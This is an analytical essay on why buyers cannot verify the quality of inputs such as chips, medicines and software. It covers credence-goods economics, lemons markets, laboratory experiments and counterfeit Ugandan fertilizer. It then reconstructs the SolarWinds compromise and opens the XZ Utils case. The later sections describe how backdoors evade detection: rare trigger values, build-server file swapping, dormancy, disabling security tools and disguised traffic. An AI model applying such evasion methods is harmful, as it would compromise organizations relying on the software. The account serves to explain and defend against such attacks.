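# Inputs that buyers cannot inspect: software, chips, medicines and what AI-run suppliers would change

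## What can a buyer learn about an input by looking, testing and using it?

An input is anything an organization buys in order to produce or deliver something else. A hospital buys medicines, infusion pumps and the software that holds its patient records. A carmaker buys chips and steel. These organizations depend on the quality of these goods, but the people who sign for a delivery often have no practical way to judge it. They can read the label and the certificate, run an acceptance test (the check an input must pass before the buyer uses it) and watch what happens afterwards. Economists have studied how markets behave when sellers know more about quality than buyers do since the early 1970s, and engineers, pharmacists and security specialists have kept records of bad inputs that got through. If AI systems come to make most of a supplier's decisions about design, production and quality,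 its buyers will still have to find out whether its goods serve them well.

### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists usually sort goods by when buyers can learn their quality. The quality of a search good shows before purchase, while the quality of an experience good shows through use. Phillip Nelson drew this distinction in 1970, and *Advertising as Information* (Nelson 1974) illustrates it with a dress and a brand of canned tuna. The style of the dress is a search quality because a customer can see it before paying. The taste of the tuna is an experience quality because the customer has to buy the tin and eat from it first. In Nelson's account, buyers of experience goods have power over the seller mainly because they can choose whether to buy the brand again.

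Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the credence good, whose quality buyers cannot reliably judge even after using it. Car repair is the standard example. The owner can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed the new part on the bill.

Later economists have used the term "credence good" in two senses, and *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) traces both to Darby and Karni. In the first, the buyer does not know what he needs but can tell how much good the purchase did him, as with the repair. In the second, he knows what he wants but cannot tell whether he got it, as with organic food or electricity from low-emission plants. Most problems with physical inputs are of the second kind. A hospital that orders a blood thinner knows what it needs but cannot see whether the vial contains it. Dulleck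 and colleagues list the provision of software among their prime examples of credence goods, and software can be one in both senses at once. A firm that buys a security product may be unsure whether it needs the product and whether the product does what the vendor claims.

These labels depend as much on the buyer's means as on the product. A chip is a credence good to a hospital, whose staff see only that the patient monitor switches on. A specialist laboratory can open the same chip, photograph its circuits and compare them with the design, if someone pays for the work. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) similarly argues that a patient with a medical education might be able to judge whether a proposed treatment is really necessary, in which case there might be no credence problem. It cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third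 more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Doctors' families may differ from other people in health and in willingness to have surgery, but the result is what one would expect if knowledge protects the buyer. What matters for an organization is therefore how much it would have to spend to find out an input's quality, and whether it would find out in time for the answer to be useful.

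### Who knows about the fault?

An input can be bad because it has an unintentional defect, because the seller skimped on quality, or because a third party tampered with it. The most useful difference between these cases is who knows about the problem.

An honest defect is one that neither the buyer nor the seller knows about at the time of sale, such as a hairline crack in a solder joint or a programmer's mistake. Sellers can have good economic reasons for not knowing. Barzel (1982), in *Measurement Cost and the Organization of Markets*, assumed that it is often too costly for a seller to work out which of its products have defects. He argued that numerous faults in a new car need not be a sign of poor workmanship, because the driver may be able to find them more cheaply than the factory could.

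When a seller cuts quality to save money, it knows something the buyer doesn't. Research on credence goods is largely about this kind of gap in knowledge. The standard example is a mechanic or doctor who diagnoses the problem correctly and then does too little, does too much, or charges for work that was never done. With manufactured inputs, the person who knows may work at a firm several steps up the supply chain, and the company whose name is on the product may know no more than its customers.

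When a product has been compromised, only the person who tampered with it knows, whether an outsider or an employee acting alone. The seller then delivers the altered product in good faith under its own name. The software company SolarWinds did this in 2020, after intruders planted a backdoor (a hidden function that stays inactive until a particular condition is met) in its network-management program.

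Even an honest seller cannot tell a buyer about an input's quality without knowing it. Accidental defects do not adapt to the buyer's tests, but a careful seller who wants to save money will spend less on whatever the buyer does not measure, and an intruder can study the acceptance test in advance and design an alteration to pass it. A testing program with an excellent record of catching accidental defects may therefore have little or no record of catching deliberate ones.

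### What testing can miss

Buyers rarely test every unit. They draw a sample, and the arithmetic of sampling sets a limit on what they can learn even when the test itself is perfect. Suppose a large shipment contains a share *p* of bad units, and the buyer picks *n* units at random and tests them. Any one pick turns up a good unit with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* are good is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The buyer wants this chance of seeing nothing wrong to be no larger than some small number α. Taking logarithms of both sides, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − *p*) is negative, gives

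$$n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a 95% chance of finding at least one bad unit, α is 0.05. The buyer then has to test 299 units if 1% of the shipment is bad, and 2,995 if 0.1% is bad. At this level of confidence, the number of tests is about three divided by the rate of bad units, *p*, so each tenfold drop in *p* requires about ten times as many tests.

A sample with no defects is weaker evidence of a sound shipment than it seems. If 100 units in a shipment of 100,000 are bad, a buyer who tests 299 units at random will find nothing wrong about 74% of the time. Missing the bad units hardly matters for paper clips but may matter a great deal for vials of an injectable drug.

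The formula also assumes that the buyer picks units at random and that the test always detects a bad one. The first assumption fails if all the bad units are in one carton at the back of the container and the inspector opens only the cartons near the door. If the test detects a bad unit only half the time, *p* is in effect halved, and the buyer must test 598 units instead of 299. If the test cannot detect the fault at all, even testing every unit in the shipment will not reveal it.

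This last case comes up often because a test usually measures a stand-in for the property the buyer cares about. Barzel gives the example of an orange, which is cheap to weigh accurately, but the customer wants juice and taste, and the skin hides both. The grower knows more about the fruit than the customer does and "may gain by making the surprise an unpleasant one." A cheaper material that shares the measured property can pass the test even when the instrument reads correctly. Tungsten has almost the same density as gold, so a gold-plated tungsten bar passes a check of weight and volume. Heparin, a blood thinner, was adulterated with a cheaper substance in 2007 and 2008 and got past routine quality tests for a similar reason. A used chip with a new date printed on it can pass an electrical test because it still works.

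Evidence that the seller supplies has the same weakness. People often advise motorists to ask the mechanic for the old part as proof that he replaced it. But *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2017) points out that the mechanic could hand over a worn part from another car, and the customer would have trouble telling the difference.

Software is different again because it comes in identical copies. If the vendor sends every customer the same program, testing a thousand copies reveals no more than testing one. The tester has to sample conditions instead, such as the input data, the settings, the date and the order of events. Suppose a program behaves properly except when it receives one particular 64-bit number (a string of 64 zeros and ones). There are 2⁶⁴ such numbers, or about 18 billion billion. A tester who tried a billion random values every second for a year would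 have about a 0.17% chance of hitting that number. By the sampling formula, with *p* equal to one in 2⁶⁴, the tester would need about 1,750 years at the same speed for a 95% chance.

An ordinary programming mistake can also cause a failure only under a rare condition, but nobody chose that condition for its rarity. Someone who plants a backdoor can choose a condition so rare that random testing has almost no chance of triggering it. They can also easily lengthen the secret number that activates the backdoor, and each extra bit doubles the tester's work.

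Hidden functions can still be detected. The 1,750 years apply to someone who can only feed in values and watch what comes out. An analyst who reads the source code, or takes the finished program apart, can look for the line that compares incoming data with a fixed number, and may find it in an afternoon. This takes access and skill, and most organizations that buy finished software have little of either.

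### Why use may settle so little

A buyer can judge tuna, Nelson's example of an experience good, at the first mouthful. He reasoned that the best strategy for buying such goods is to try a certain number of brands and then stay with the best of them. This works only if each trial shows the buyer how good the product is, and with many inputs a trial does not show that.

One reason is that the harm comes late. An implant may rupture years after the operation, and a backdoor may lie idle until its owner chooses to use it. Meanwhile, the buyer keeps ordering from the same supplier, and because each order seems satisfactory, its confidence grows while the fault is already there.

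Outcomes are also an unreliable guide to quality, because good results can follow bad service and vice versa. Winand Emons gives two examples in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*. New brake shoes work just as well if the old ones had plenty of life left, so good brakes do not show that the replacement was needed. A wisdom tooth may start to hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last dental checkup, so the toothache does not show that the dentist neglected it.

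Chance variation in patients' outcomes can hide a defect in a medicine. Suppose a properly made medicine cures 80% of patients and a weakened version cures 70%, a difference that would be a serious public-health problem across a country. To detect it by the usual conventions of medical research (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real difference), someone would have to follow roughly 290 patients on each version. A doctor who prescribes the medicine to twenty people a year sees too few patients to detect the difference, however attentive she is.

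When something goes wrong after a buyer uses an input, the input may not be the cause. Kerschbamer and Sutter describe a car that breaks down a few weeks after a seemingly successful repair. The mechanic may have done too little, but the breakdown may also have an unrelated cause, or the driver may have neglected the maintenance. They raise this as a difficulty for courts, which have to decide whether the seller is to blame, but an organization deciding whether to keep a supplier has the same difficulty. When a patient on a ward gets worse, the cause may be the medicine, the wrong dose, a mistaken diagnosis, an infection or the disease itself. When a server crashes, the cause may be the memory chips, the operating system, the power supply or a recent update.

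Even an organization that could rule out the other causes may have nothing to compare its experience with. Dulleck and Kerschbamer give the example of a car that needs only a motor adjustment but gets a new engine. The owner "does not even perceive the difference," because the car runs either way. More generally, Chiu and Karni (2020) write in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* that a customer can usually judge afterwards whether a service was sufficient to solve the problem, but not whether it was necessary. Similarly, a hospital that buys all of its saline from one firm knows how its patients fare on that saline, but not how they would have fared on another.

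Dulleck and colleagues note that extra quality in a credence good, as they define it, is worth nothing to the buyer once the good is sufficient for the need, whereas better quality in an experience good is always worth more. Much of what organizations pay for in an input is this kind of margin, which has no visible effect on an ordinary day. For example, a chip graded for high temperatures does the same work in a cool room as an ordinary chip. A buyer who paid for the better grade but received the ordinary one will see no difference until the cooling fails, and will then probably blame the cooling rather than the chip.

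Buyers can learn something from use. If a mechanic does too little, the car often still will not start, and the owner notices at once, even if he could not prove the cause in court. Use is good at exposing large, immediate failures with one plausible cause. Big organizations could also learn more from use than individuals can. A chain of hospitals, for example, treats enough patients to detect a ten-point difference in cure rates. But staff have to record which batch each patient received before throwing away the packaging, and then compare the batches.

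### What it costs to find out

Some tests destroy the thing tested. A pharmacist who opens a vial to analyze the contents cannot then give it to a patient. Suppose a hospital buys 3,000 vials, three of which are bad. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of the three, it would have to use up 1,895 vials, or 63% of what it bought. (The general formula would give a larger number because it assumes the sample is a tiny fraction of the shipment.) A laboratory can also learn a good deal about a chip by stripping it down layer by layer, but this destroys the chip. Whether the findings apply to the remaining chips depends on whether they all came from the same source.

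Sometimes the test would harm the patient. Kerschbamer and Sutter note that a doctor can typically verify the quality of a breast implant only by removing it. Chiu and Karni observe that some medical diagnoses require an invasive procedure, which can make a second opinion prohibitively expensive.

Even when checking does no damage, skilled attention is expensive, and checking can cost a large share of what a product is worth. Barzel describes a sporting-goods shop that cut the price of a batch of sneakers to almost a third of normal because the size markings were missing, though nothing else was wrong with them. He inferred that measuring the shoes, and perhaps convincing customers that they had no other fault, would have cost the shop more than half the retail price.

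The seller is often the cheapest person to ask, because having one person diagnose and fix a problem costs less than paying two. Chiu and Karni identify this saving and the buyer's lack of expertise as the two ingredients of the original 1973 analysis. A mechanic already has the engine open, so a customer who wants an independent view must pay someone else to open it again. Similarly, a firm that wants an outside review of its vendor's code must pay the reviewers to learn what the vendor's engineers already know.

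Barzel's model adds another reason why checking tends to shift to the seller. If buyers do the sorting, they examine the same items repeatedly. A shopper who wants only the best quarter of the oranges has to look at about four for each one bought, while a seller who sorts them in advance looks at each orange once. Barzel concluded that when both sides can measure at the same cost, competition will push the work onto the seller. This is sensible for accidental defects, and much of the quality control in any factory exists for that reason. It offers much less protection when the seller is skimping on quality, and it does not help against tampering after the seller's last check.

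*Trust, but Verify* (Kim, 2025) finds that cheaper checking need not make buyers better off. In its model, an expert posts a list of prices, sees what is wrong and recommends a treatment, and the consumer can then pay to verify the recommendation. The consumer gains nothing from the market if verification is prohibitively expensive, because distrust leads to the wasteful rejection of treatments, or if it is free, because the expert captures the entire value of the treatment. Both sides benefit only over a range of costs in between. The model has a single expert who sets the prices, so it may fit a specialist drug with one manufacturer better than a commodity chip that a large buyer can get from a dozen distributors.

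## What happens in markets where buyers cannot judge quality?

Buyers who cannot tell good inputs from bad ones will pay the same price for both. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed that this can shrink a market or close it, even when every item is worth more to buyers than to sellers.

### How bad goods drive out good ones

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes a market for used cars, where "lemons" is American slang for the bad ones. The argument applies equally well to surplus chips. Suppose traders hold chips worth between $0 and $200 to them, with every value equally common. If equipment makers knew each chip's quality, they would pay one and a half times what it is worth to the trader, so both sides would gain if all the chips were sold.

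But the equipment makers know only what the average chip is like. If every chip were for sale, the average one would be worth $100 to a trader and $150 to a buyer, so buyers would offer at most $150. At that price, traders keep the chips that are worth more than $150 to them. The chips still on offer are worth $75 on average to the traders and $112.50 to the buyers. When the price falls to $112.50, traders withdraw the best of the remaining chips, and buyers' highest offer falls to about $84. The price keeps falling by a quarter each round because, at any price *p*, the chips on offer are worth *p*/2 on average to the traders and three quarters of *p* to the buyers. Buyers therefore refuse to pay any price at which traders would sell, and no chips are traded.

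Markets do not always unravel this far. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), which explains the work behind Akerlof's Nobel prize, gives a version with only two qualities. Say a good chip is worth $80 to a trader and $100 to a buyer, and a bad chip is worth $20 and $30. If 20% of the chips are bad, a chip picked at random is worth $86 to a buyer, and the owners of good chips can still sell at a profit. If 40% are bad, a random chip is worth only $72, so those owners withdraw. Only bad chips are left, and they sell for $30 or less. In general, the good sellers leave when

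$$v_H > \lambda w_L + (1-\lambda)\,w_H$$

where *v_H* is what a good chip is worth to its seller, *w_H* and *w_L* are what good and bad chips are worth to a buyer, and λ is the share of bad ones. With these numbers the tipping point is about 29%. A market can therefore absorb some bad goods without much visible trouble and then lose all its good ones after a fairly small increase.

Akerlof argued that the cost of dishonesty includes this lost trade as well as the money that cheated buyers lose. He described deliberate adulteration in India, where housewives had to pick stones out of rice from the local bazaar because sellers had mixed in stones of the same color and shape as the grains.

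Akerlof's traders decide only whether to sell goods whose quality is already fixed, while a manufacturer decides how good to make the next batch. The manufacturer still has a similar problem. When buyers judge a whole market by its average, a manufacturer that makes a better batch bears the full cost, but most of the reward goes to the other sellers.

### What would make a knowledgeable seller honest?

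Dulleck and Kerschbamer modeled a seller who chooses what to supply and knows better than the customer what the customer needs. Their examples are mostly repairs and medical treatment, but the model can also describe a factory buying a part for a machine.

Suppose a factory needs a part for a machine. Half the time a standard part is good enough, and otherwise only a premium part will work. The standard part costs the seller 2 and the premium part costs 6. A part that works is worth 10 to the factory, and a part that fails is worth nothing. If they do not trade, each side gets 1.6 from doing something else. The seller inspects the machine and learns which part it needs, but the factory does not know.

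The seller can cheat in three ways. Undertreatment means supplying the standard part when only the premium one will work. Overtreatment means supplying the premium part when the standard one would do. Overcharging means supplying a standard part that works but billing for a premium one.

With no safeguards, the seller makes the most money by always supplying the standard part and billing for the premium one. The factory expects this. A standard part works half the time, so it is worth 5 on average, and the factory could get 1.6 elsewhere. If prices are whole numbers, it will therefore pay at most 3. At that price the seller would earn 1, less than the 1.6 it gets by staying out. The two sides therefore don't trade, even though an honest sale would create an average gain of 6 for them to share.

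In this model, liability means the seller must supply a part that works. The seller can still bill every part as premium, so the factory treats the premium price as the only price and will pay up to 8. The seller does best by supplying the cheapest part that works, which costs 4 on average and leaves a profit of 4. The false billing does no harm because it amounts to a flat fee.

Verifiability means that the factory can see which part it received, so the seller has to bill for that part, but the factory still cannot tell whether it needed that part. The seller therefore chooses what to supply based on its profit margins. If the standard part sells for 6 and the premium part for 8, the seller earns 4 on the standard part and 2 on the premium part, and will always supply the standard part. If the prices are 6 and 10, it earns 4 either way and has no reason to supply the wrong one. Buyers can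 work this out from the price list, so a seller makes the most money by posting prices that give it the same margin on both parts.

In theory, either safeguard is enough if customers are alike in what they are likely to need and what a solution is worth to them, and if they stay with the seller who made the diagnosis. If customers differ, a seller with market power may diagnose some honestly and sell others the premium product without a serious diagnosis. If second opinions are cheap and buyers cannot see what they received, some sellers may specialize in minor problems, and customers with major ones will pay for two diagnoses.

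Dulleck and Kerschbamer also assume that customers know the seller's costs, which they call "obviously a very strong assumption." Under verifiability, buyers need this knowledge to work out the seller's margins. A hospital reading a supplier's price list usually does not know what each item cost to make.

### What happened when people played the game

Dulleck and colleagues tested the theory on 936 undergraduates, using the same costs, values and probabilities as in the factory example. Groups of four buyers and four sellers traded over a computer network for 16 rounds. In each round, sellers posted prices, buyers decided whether to trade, and sellers then learned what the buyer needed and chose what to supply and what to charge. Buyers saw their earnings after each round. The students earned 14 euros on average, so sellers could gain a small amount of real money by cheating.

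The researchers switched four conditions on or off, which gave 16 versions of the market. With liability, the software stopped sellers from supplying a product too poor for the buyer's need. With verifiability, it made them charge the posted price of whatever they supplied. With reputation, buyers could recognize sellers and see the results of their own past trades with them, but not other buyers' results. With competition, buyers could compare all four sellers' prices and choose a seller, instead of being assigned one at random.

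The table shows the share of the possible gain from trade that players achieved in each version of Dulleck and colleagues' experiment, after subtracting what players could earn without trading.

| Safeguard | Neither reputation nor competition | Reputation only | Competition only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| Liability | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| Verifiability | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
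| Liability and verifiability | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

Liability made by far the largest difference. In markets without reputation or competition, it raised the share of buyers who traded from 45% to 82%. Sellers still overcharged in 75% of the cases where they could, but this cost buyers little because the gaps between sellers' two prices were small. Liability raised the average price from 7.08 to 7.77, but buyers' average earnings still rose from 1.00 to 2.12 a round. Without liability, the average buyer earned less than the 1.6 they would have collected by staying out of the market.

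In the market with no safeguards, reputation raised the share of buyers who traded from 45% to 63% and reduced overcharging from 88% to 62%. But sellers still undertreated buyers who needed the better product 56% of the time, compared with 53% without reputation. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that being able to recognize sellers may have made buyers too trusting.

Competition mainly lowered prices. With no safeguards, the average price fell from 7.08 to 5.35 and 73% of buyers traded, but sellers did not become more honest. Competition combined with liability gave buyers good products at low prices, but sellers earned less than they would have by staying out of the market, which real firms could not sustain for long.

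### Where the theory failed

Nearly half of buyers traded even with no safeguards, where the theory predicts no trade, and 27% of sellers supplied the right quality in all 16 rounds although nothing forced them to. Buyers learned from bad experiences. In the markets without liability, reputation or competition, they traded 57% of the time after receiving a good enough product and 32% after receiving one that failed. Trade declined over the rounds but did not stop.

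The theory's predictions were least accurate for verifiability, which should have worked as well as liability but had almost no effect on its own. Prices with equal margins on both products were supposed to keep sellers honest, but sellers posted them in only about 4% of cases. The most common prices were 6 for the standard product and 8 for the premium one. These would have split the gains evenly if the seller was honest, but they gave the seller twice as much profit on the standard product.

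Equal margins did not guarantee honesty either. Sellers who posted them overtreated 40% of the buyers who needed only the standard product. At prices of 4 and 8, the equal-margin list that sellers chose most often, the seller earns 2 whichever product it supplies. A buyer who needs the standard product gains 6 if he receives it but only 2 if he receives the premium one. A seller who dislikes earning less than the customer can supply the premium product to equalize their gains without reducing its own. Dulleck and colleagues argue that such feelings about fairness, which differ from seller to seller, explain why verifiability failed. Liability worked better because it ruled out undertreatment whatever the sellers' motives.

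A company with a pricing department may mind earning less than its customers less than a student would, so verifiability might work better between firms than it did between students. The liability result probably overstates how well real liability works, because the software made undertreatment impossible, whereas a court can only make a seller pay afterwards, if the buyer notices the fault and can prove it.

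### Why reputation weakens when buyers rarely catch cheating

Akerlof saw brand names as a partial remedy for uncertainty about quality, because they let disappointed customers retaliate by buying less in the future. Huck, Lünser and Tyran found that reputation had a large effect in laboratory markets for experience goods, where buyers always discovered cheating. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that reputation had less effect in their own later experiment because cheating could go unnoticed. A buyer who needed only the standard product and received it would never learn that the seller would have supplied the same product even if the buyer had needed a better one.

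A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Imagine a seller who earns a profit of π in each period. By cutting quality it can save an extra *s* in that period, but there is a chance *q* that its customers find out and never buy from it again. The discount factor δ is what a dollar of next period's profit is worth to the seller today. If the seller keeps its customers, its future profits are worth δπ + δ²π + δ³π and so on, which adds up to πδ/(1 − δ). Cutting quality puts all of this at risk with probability *q*, so a seller who cares only about money stays honest if

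$$s \le \frac{\pi\delta q}{1-\delta}$$

The same limit applies to a seller who plans to cut quality every period until caught, because it faces the same choice each time.

With a profit per period of π = 10 and a discount factor of δ = 0.9, future business is worth 90 to the seller. If customers have a 50% chance of finding out that the seller cheated, it stays honest as long as cheating saves no more than 45, or four and a half periods' profit. If they have a 1% chance, the limit falls to 0.9, less than a tenth of one period's profit. Almost any worthwhile saving on materials or testing would then tempt the seller to cheat.

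Delay weakens reputation too. If customers have a 50% chance of discovering a single act of cheating, but only ten periods later than in the basic case, the seller keeps its profits in the meantime and the limit falls from 45 to about 16. Mistaken blame has a similar effect. Suppose a cheating seller has a 50% chance of losing its customers, but an honest seller also has a 5% chance each period of losing them over a failure that was not its fault. The honest seller's future profits are then less certain, so it has less to lose by cheating, and the limit falls from 45 to about 28.

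The limit also rises with the profit margin. If competition cuts the seller's normal profit from 10 to 2, the most it would forgo to protect its reputation at *q* = 0.5 falls from 45 to 9. Buyers of goods such as generic drugs choose mainly on price, which may therefore reduce the supplier's incentive to be careful.

Buyers can improve their chances by sharing what they find. If fifty customers each had a separate 1% chance of noticing a fault, there would be a 39% chance that at least one noticed it, and if that customer warned the rest, the limit would rise from 0.9 to about 36. This works only if the customers check different things, rather than running the same test on identical copies of a program.

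### Fertilizer and seed in Uganda

Farmers know what fertilizer they want, and the label states how much nitrogen the bag should contain, but they cannot see how much is in it. Rain, pests and soil also affect the harvest, so a poor crop does not show that the fertilizer was bad. Under the formula for reputation, a shop or supplier risks little by selling weak fertilizer.

Bold, Kaizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Lemon Technologies and Adoption*, bought fertilizer and hybrid maize seed in local markets in Uganda and tested them. The fertilizer was missing 30% of its nutrient, and they estimated that less than half of the hybrid seed was authentic. A farmer who pays full price for such a bag of fertilizer pays 43% more per kilogram of nutrient than the label implies. The fertilizer work sampled 129 agricultural shops and ran from June 2013 to May 2014, according to the project page, *Does Poor-Quality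 Hinder Agricultural Technology Adoption?* (ATAI).

The researchers asked whether poor quality could explain why so few farmers use these products. Their earlier policy brief, *Low quality, low returns, low adoption* (Bold, Kaizzi and colleagues, 2015), put the average return on the fertilizer and seed they bought at −12.2% and called poor quality a major reason for farmers' reluctance. The published paper says more cautiously that average returns were low. *Vanishing Returns*, a World Bank paper that draws on the study, adds that 30% of herbicide samples in separate research by Ashour and colleagues contained less than three quarters of the active ingredient they should have.

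This looks much like Akerlof's market. Quality is poor, and many people who might gain from a good product do not buy. But the market has not disappeared, just as trade continued in the laboratory when theory predicted it would stop. Farmers may also hold back because of a lack of cash or the risk of drought, so the low quality alone does not show how many more would buy if the bags were full strength. The figures also come from one country's shops about a decade ago, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere.

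The 2015 brief also says it was unclear where in the supply chain the quality deteriorated. A factory may have made weak fertilizer, a wholesaler may have diluted it, or it may have spoiled in storage. A shopkeeper who resells sealed bags may know no more about the contents than the farmer.

### When the seller does not know either

Akerlof's market unravels because the sellers know which goods are best and hold them back. He noted that trade survives if both sides are equally ignorant. In the chip example, a trader who could not tell the chips apart would value each at the average of $100, and buyers would value it at $150, so any price in between would suit both and all the chips would sell. Some buyers would still get worthless chips, but they would not see a shrinking market or falling price as a warning.

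A vendor that unknowingly ships an intruder's backdoor is in much the same position. Its customers don't know about the backdoor either, so they renew their contracts and the vendor charges its usual price.

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, the expert seller always makes the right diagnosis. They exclude sellers who cannot diagnose a problem or do not try hard enough, because they consider these difficulties less specific to credence goods. That is reasonable for a study of fraud, but it omits the main problem with a compromised product. Verifiability, as they define it, does not help with such a product, since the vendor supplied the version it meant to supply and billed for it correctly. Equal profit margins do not help either, because the vendor was never tempted to cheat.

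Liability can still change the vendor's behavior by giving it a financial reason to look for faults it does not know about. Suppose a new release has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor, an inspection would find the backdoor 60% of the time, and an undetected backdoor would cost customers $50 million. If the vendor had to cover the whole loss, the inspection would save it $300,000 on average (1% × 60% × $50 million) and would be worth paying for at any price below that. Without liability, the vendor would count only its own losses, such as revenue from customers who might leave.

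The rule has to make vendors pay even for faults they did not know about. Otherwise, a vendor could avoid paying by never looking for them. Similarly, if the Ugandan shopkeeper had to compensate farmers for weak fertilizer, she would have a reason to test a few bags or change wholesalers, even if she had never tampered with a bag herself.

How much the vendor will spend on inspection depends on how much compensation it expects to pay. If customers could trace the damage to the vendor and win compensation in only one case in ten, the inspection would be worth $30,000 to the vendor instead of $300,000. It would also be worth only $30,000 to a small company with $5 million in assets, even if customers always won, because the company could not pay more than it had.

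Longer liability periods would cover faults that appear late, but also more breakdowns that the seller did not cause. Dulleck and Kerschbamer add that buyers who expect full compensation have less reason to look after the product. Software buyers, for example, might put off updates or leave a server open to the internet.

Making the vendor liable also cannot produce a test that works. If the inspection found only 1% of backdoors instead of 60%, it would be worth $5,000 to a vendor facing the full $50 million loss. Raising the damages would make the vendor willing to spend more, but it might buy insurance or stop selling the product. Even a conscientious vendor will ship a backdoor that an intruder has designed to pass the inspection.

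## How does compromised software reach buyers who check it?

In 2020, SolarWinds unknowingly sent its customers a backdoor in updates to Orion, a program that businesses and governments use to monitor their computer networks. The customers included government departments and security companies, which check software more carefully than most buyers do. The US and UK governments attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service in April 2021, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *SolarWinds Compromise* (2023).

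### How the intruders altered Orion

Nobody has established how the intruders first got in. In a May 2021 update, SolarWinds listed three likely routes: an undiscovered flaw in another company's product, guessed passwords, or a message that tricked an employee. Early accounts, such as iTnews' *Researchers detail SolarWinds code injection attack* (2021), dated the break-in to September 2019. SolarWinds later found that the intruders had been inside its development systems and email for at least nine months before a trial run in October 2019, so they must have arrived by about January 2019.

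The intruders tampered with the build system, the machines and programs that turn source code into the software customers install, and left the company's stored source code alone. CrowdStrike, a security firm that worked on the investigation, describes their tool in its analysis *SUNSPOT*. The tool, also called SUNSPOT, ran on a build server. When an Orion build started, it swapped one source file for a version that contained the backdoor, then restored the original when the build finished, so a programmer who opened the file later would have seen only clean code.

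A failed build would have prompted SolarWinds' engineers to investigate, so the intruders took care not to cause one. SUNSPOT checked that the file it was replacing was the version it was built to replace, and the intruders suppressed warnings that their code might have set off. CrowdStrike dates SUNSPOT to about 20 February 2020. SolarWinds signed an altered component on 24 March and released altered builds until June, when the intruders removed their code from the company's systems.

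FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* made the backdoor public and named it SUNBURST. The backdoor did nothing for up to two weeks after installation, then contacted the intruders' computers and identified the organization it was in. The intruders then chose which organizations to pursue, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

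The intruders pursued very few of the customers who downloaded the compromised software. SolarWinds' records showed up to 18,000 downloads of the affected versions, but some customers never installed them and others ran them on servers without internet access, where the SUNBURST backdoor could not reach its controllers. The company estimated that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 customers through SUNBURST. It had commercial and legal reasons to prefer a low number, but the US government's count, reported by SecurityWeek, was only slightly higher, at nine federal agencies and roughly 100 companies, or about 0.6% of the downloads.

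### What could a careful customer have checked?

SolarWinds posted the compromised update on its official site with a genuine digital signature, so a careful customer could have confirmed that it came from SolarWinds. A vendor signs a file by running a calculation on it with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the signature belongs to that exact file. The update would have passed this check because the intruders had altered the component before SolarWinds signed it.

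The customer could also have tried the update on a test machine. Orion still monitored networks properly, so a test of its functions would have found nothing wrong. A ten-day trial would probably have ended before the backdoor became active, and a longer trial on a network with no internet connection would not have shown it receiving commands. Security software was not much more help, because SUNBURST checked for certain antivirus and analysis tools and switched some of them off or stayed inactive while others were running.

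The intruders made the data Orion sent to an outside computer look like traffic from a legitimate feature that reported to SolarWinds, which made it harder for someone watching the network to notice. A customer who let the server contact only a short list of approved addresses could have blocked the traffic without recognizing it as hostile. This precaution limits what bad software can do, whether or not the customer has judged the software.

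The US Justice Department saw unusual traffic in late May 2020 from a server running a trial version of Orion, according to Wired's reporting, quoted in Schneier on Security's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (2023). Its investigators asked SolarWinds about a specific file, but the company's engineers could not find a vulnerability in their code, according to a further extract in beSpacific's *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply-Chain Hack Ever*. The traffic was a real warning sign, but neither side understood it, and after weeks of discussion they stopped communicating with the question unresolved. Engineers who read the stored source code would have found nothing wrong, because the backdoor was only in the finished program.

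Other customers could not have warned buyers. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc.*, told two congressional committees that the victims did not know they had been compromised until law enforcement or a business partner told them. If a customer had called every other Orion user in the summer of 2020, almost all of them would have said they were satisfied.

### How FireEye found the backdoor

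FireEye, a security company that used Orion, discovered its own breach through a clue unrelated to Orion. In late November 2020, its staff looked into an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. Such alerts are common when a popular new phone comes out, but the staff followed it up and learned that the employee had not registered the phone and that someone else was in the network. The intruders had been there for several months, according to Dark Reading's *SolarWinds Attackers Lurked for 'Several Months' in FireEye's Network*.

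More than 100 FireEye employees worked on the investigation. They examined a SolarWinds server only after exhausting nearly every other lead on how the intruders got in. They then converted the whole Orion platform back into a form that specialists could read and found the extra code. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and published its findings the next day, 264 days after SolarWinds signed the altered component.

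Any customer with the right skills could in principle have reverse-engineered Orion in April. But a large organization runs hundreds of programs that change every few weeks, and FireEye examined Orion only after it had strong evidence of a break-in. Palo Alto Networks also saw part of the attack when its software blocked the intruders' next step on one of its own SolarWinds servers, Unit 42 reports. Still, Senator Mark Warner said at a hearing that neither the government's multibillion-dollar cybersecurity apparatus nor anyone else had detected the hack before FireEye's announcement, The Washington Times (2021) reported.

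### XZ Utils and the half-second delay

SolarWinds was an honest vendor that intruders deceived. In the XZ Utils case of 2024, one of the project's trusted maintainers appears to have planted the backdoor. XZ Utils is free software for compressing files. Many Linux systems include it, so organizations that have never heard of it depend on it.

In March 2024 the software engineer Andres Freund noticed that remote logins to some of his Linux machines were using too much processing power. His message to a security mailing list, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), reports that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. A memory-checking tool had also produced errors. Freund traced both problems to XZ. The login program does not use XZ directly, but several Linux distributions (organizations that assemble Linux and other programs into a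 complete system) had modified it to work with another component that does.

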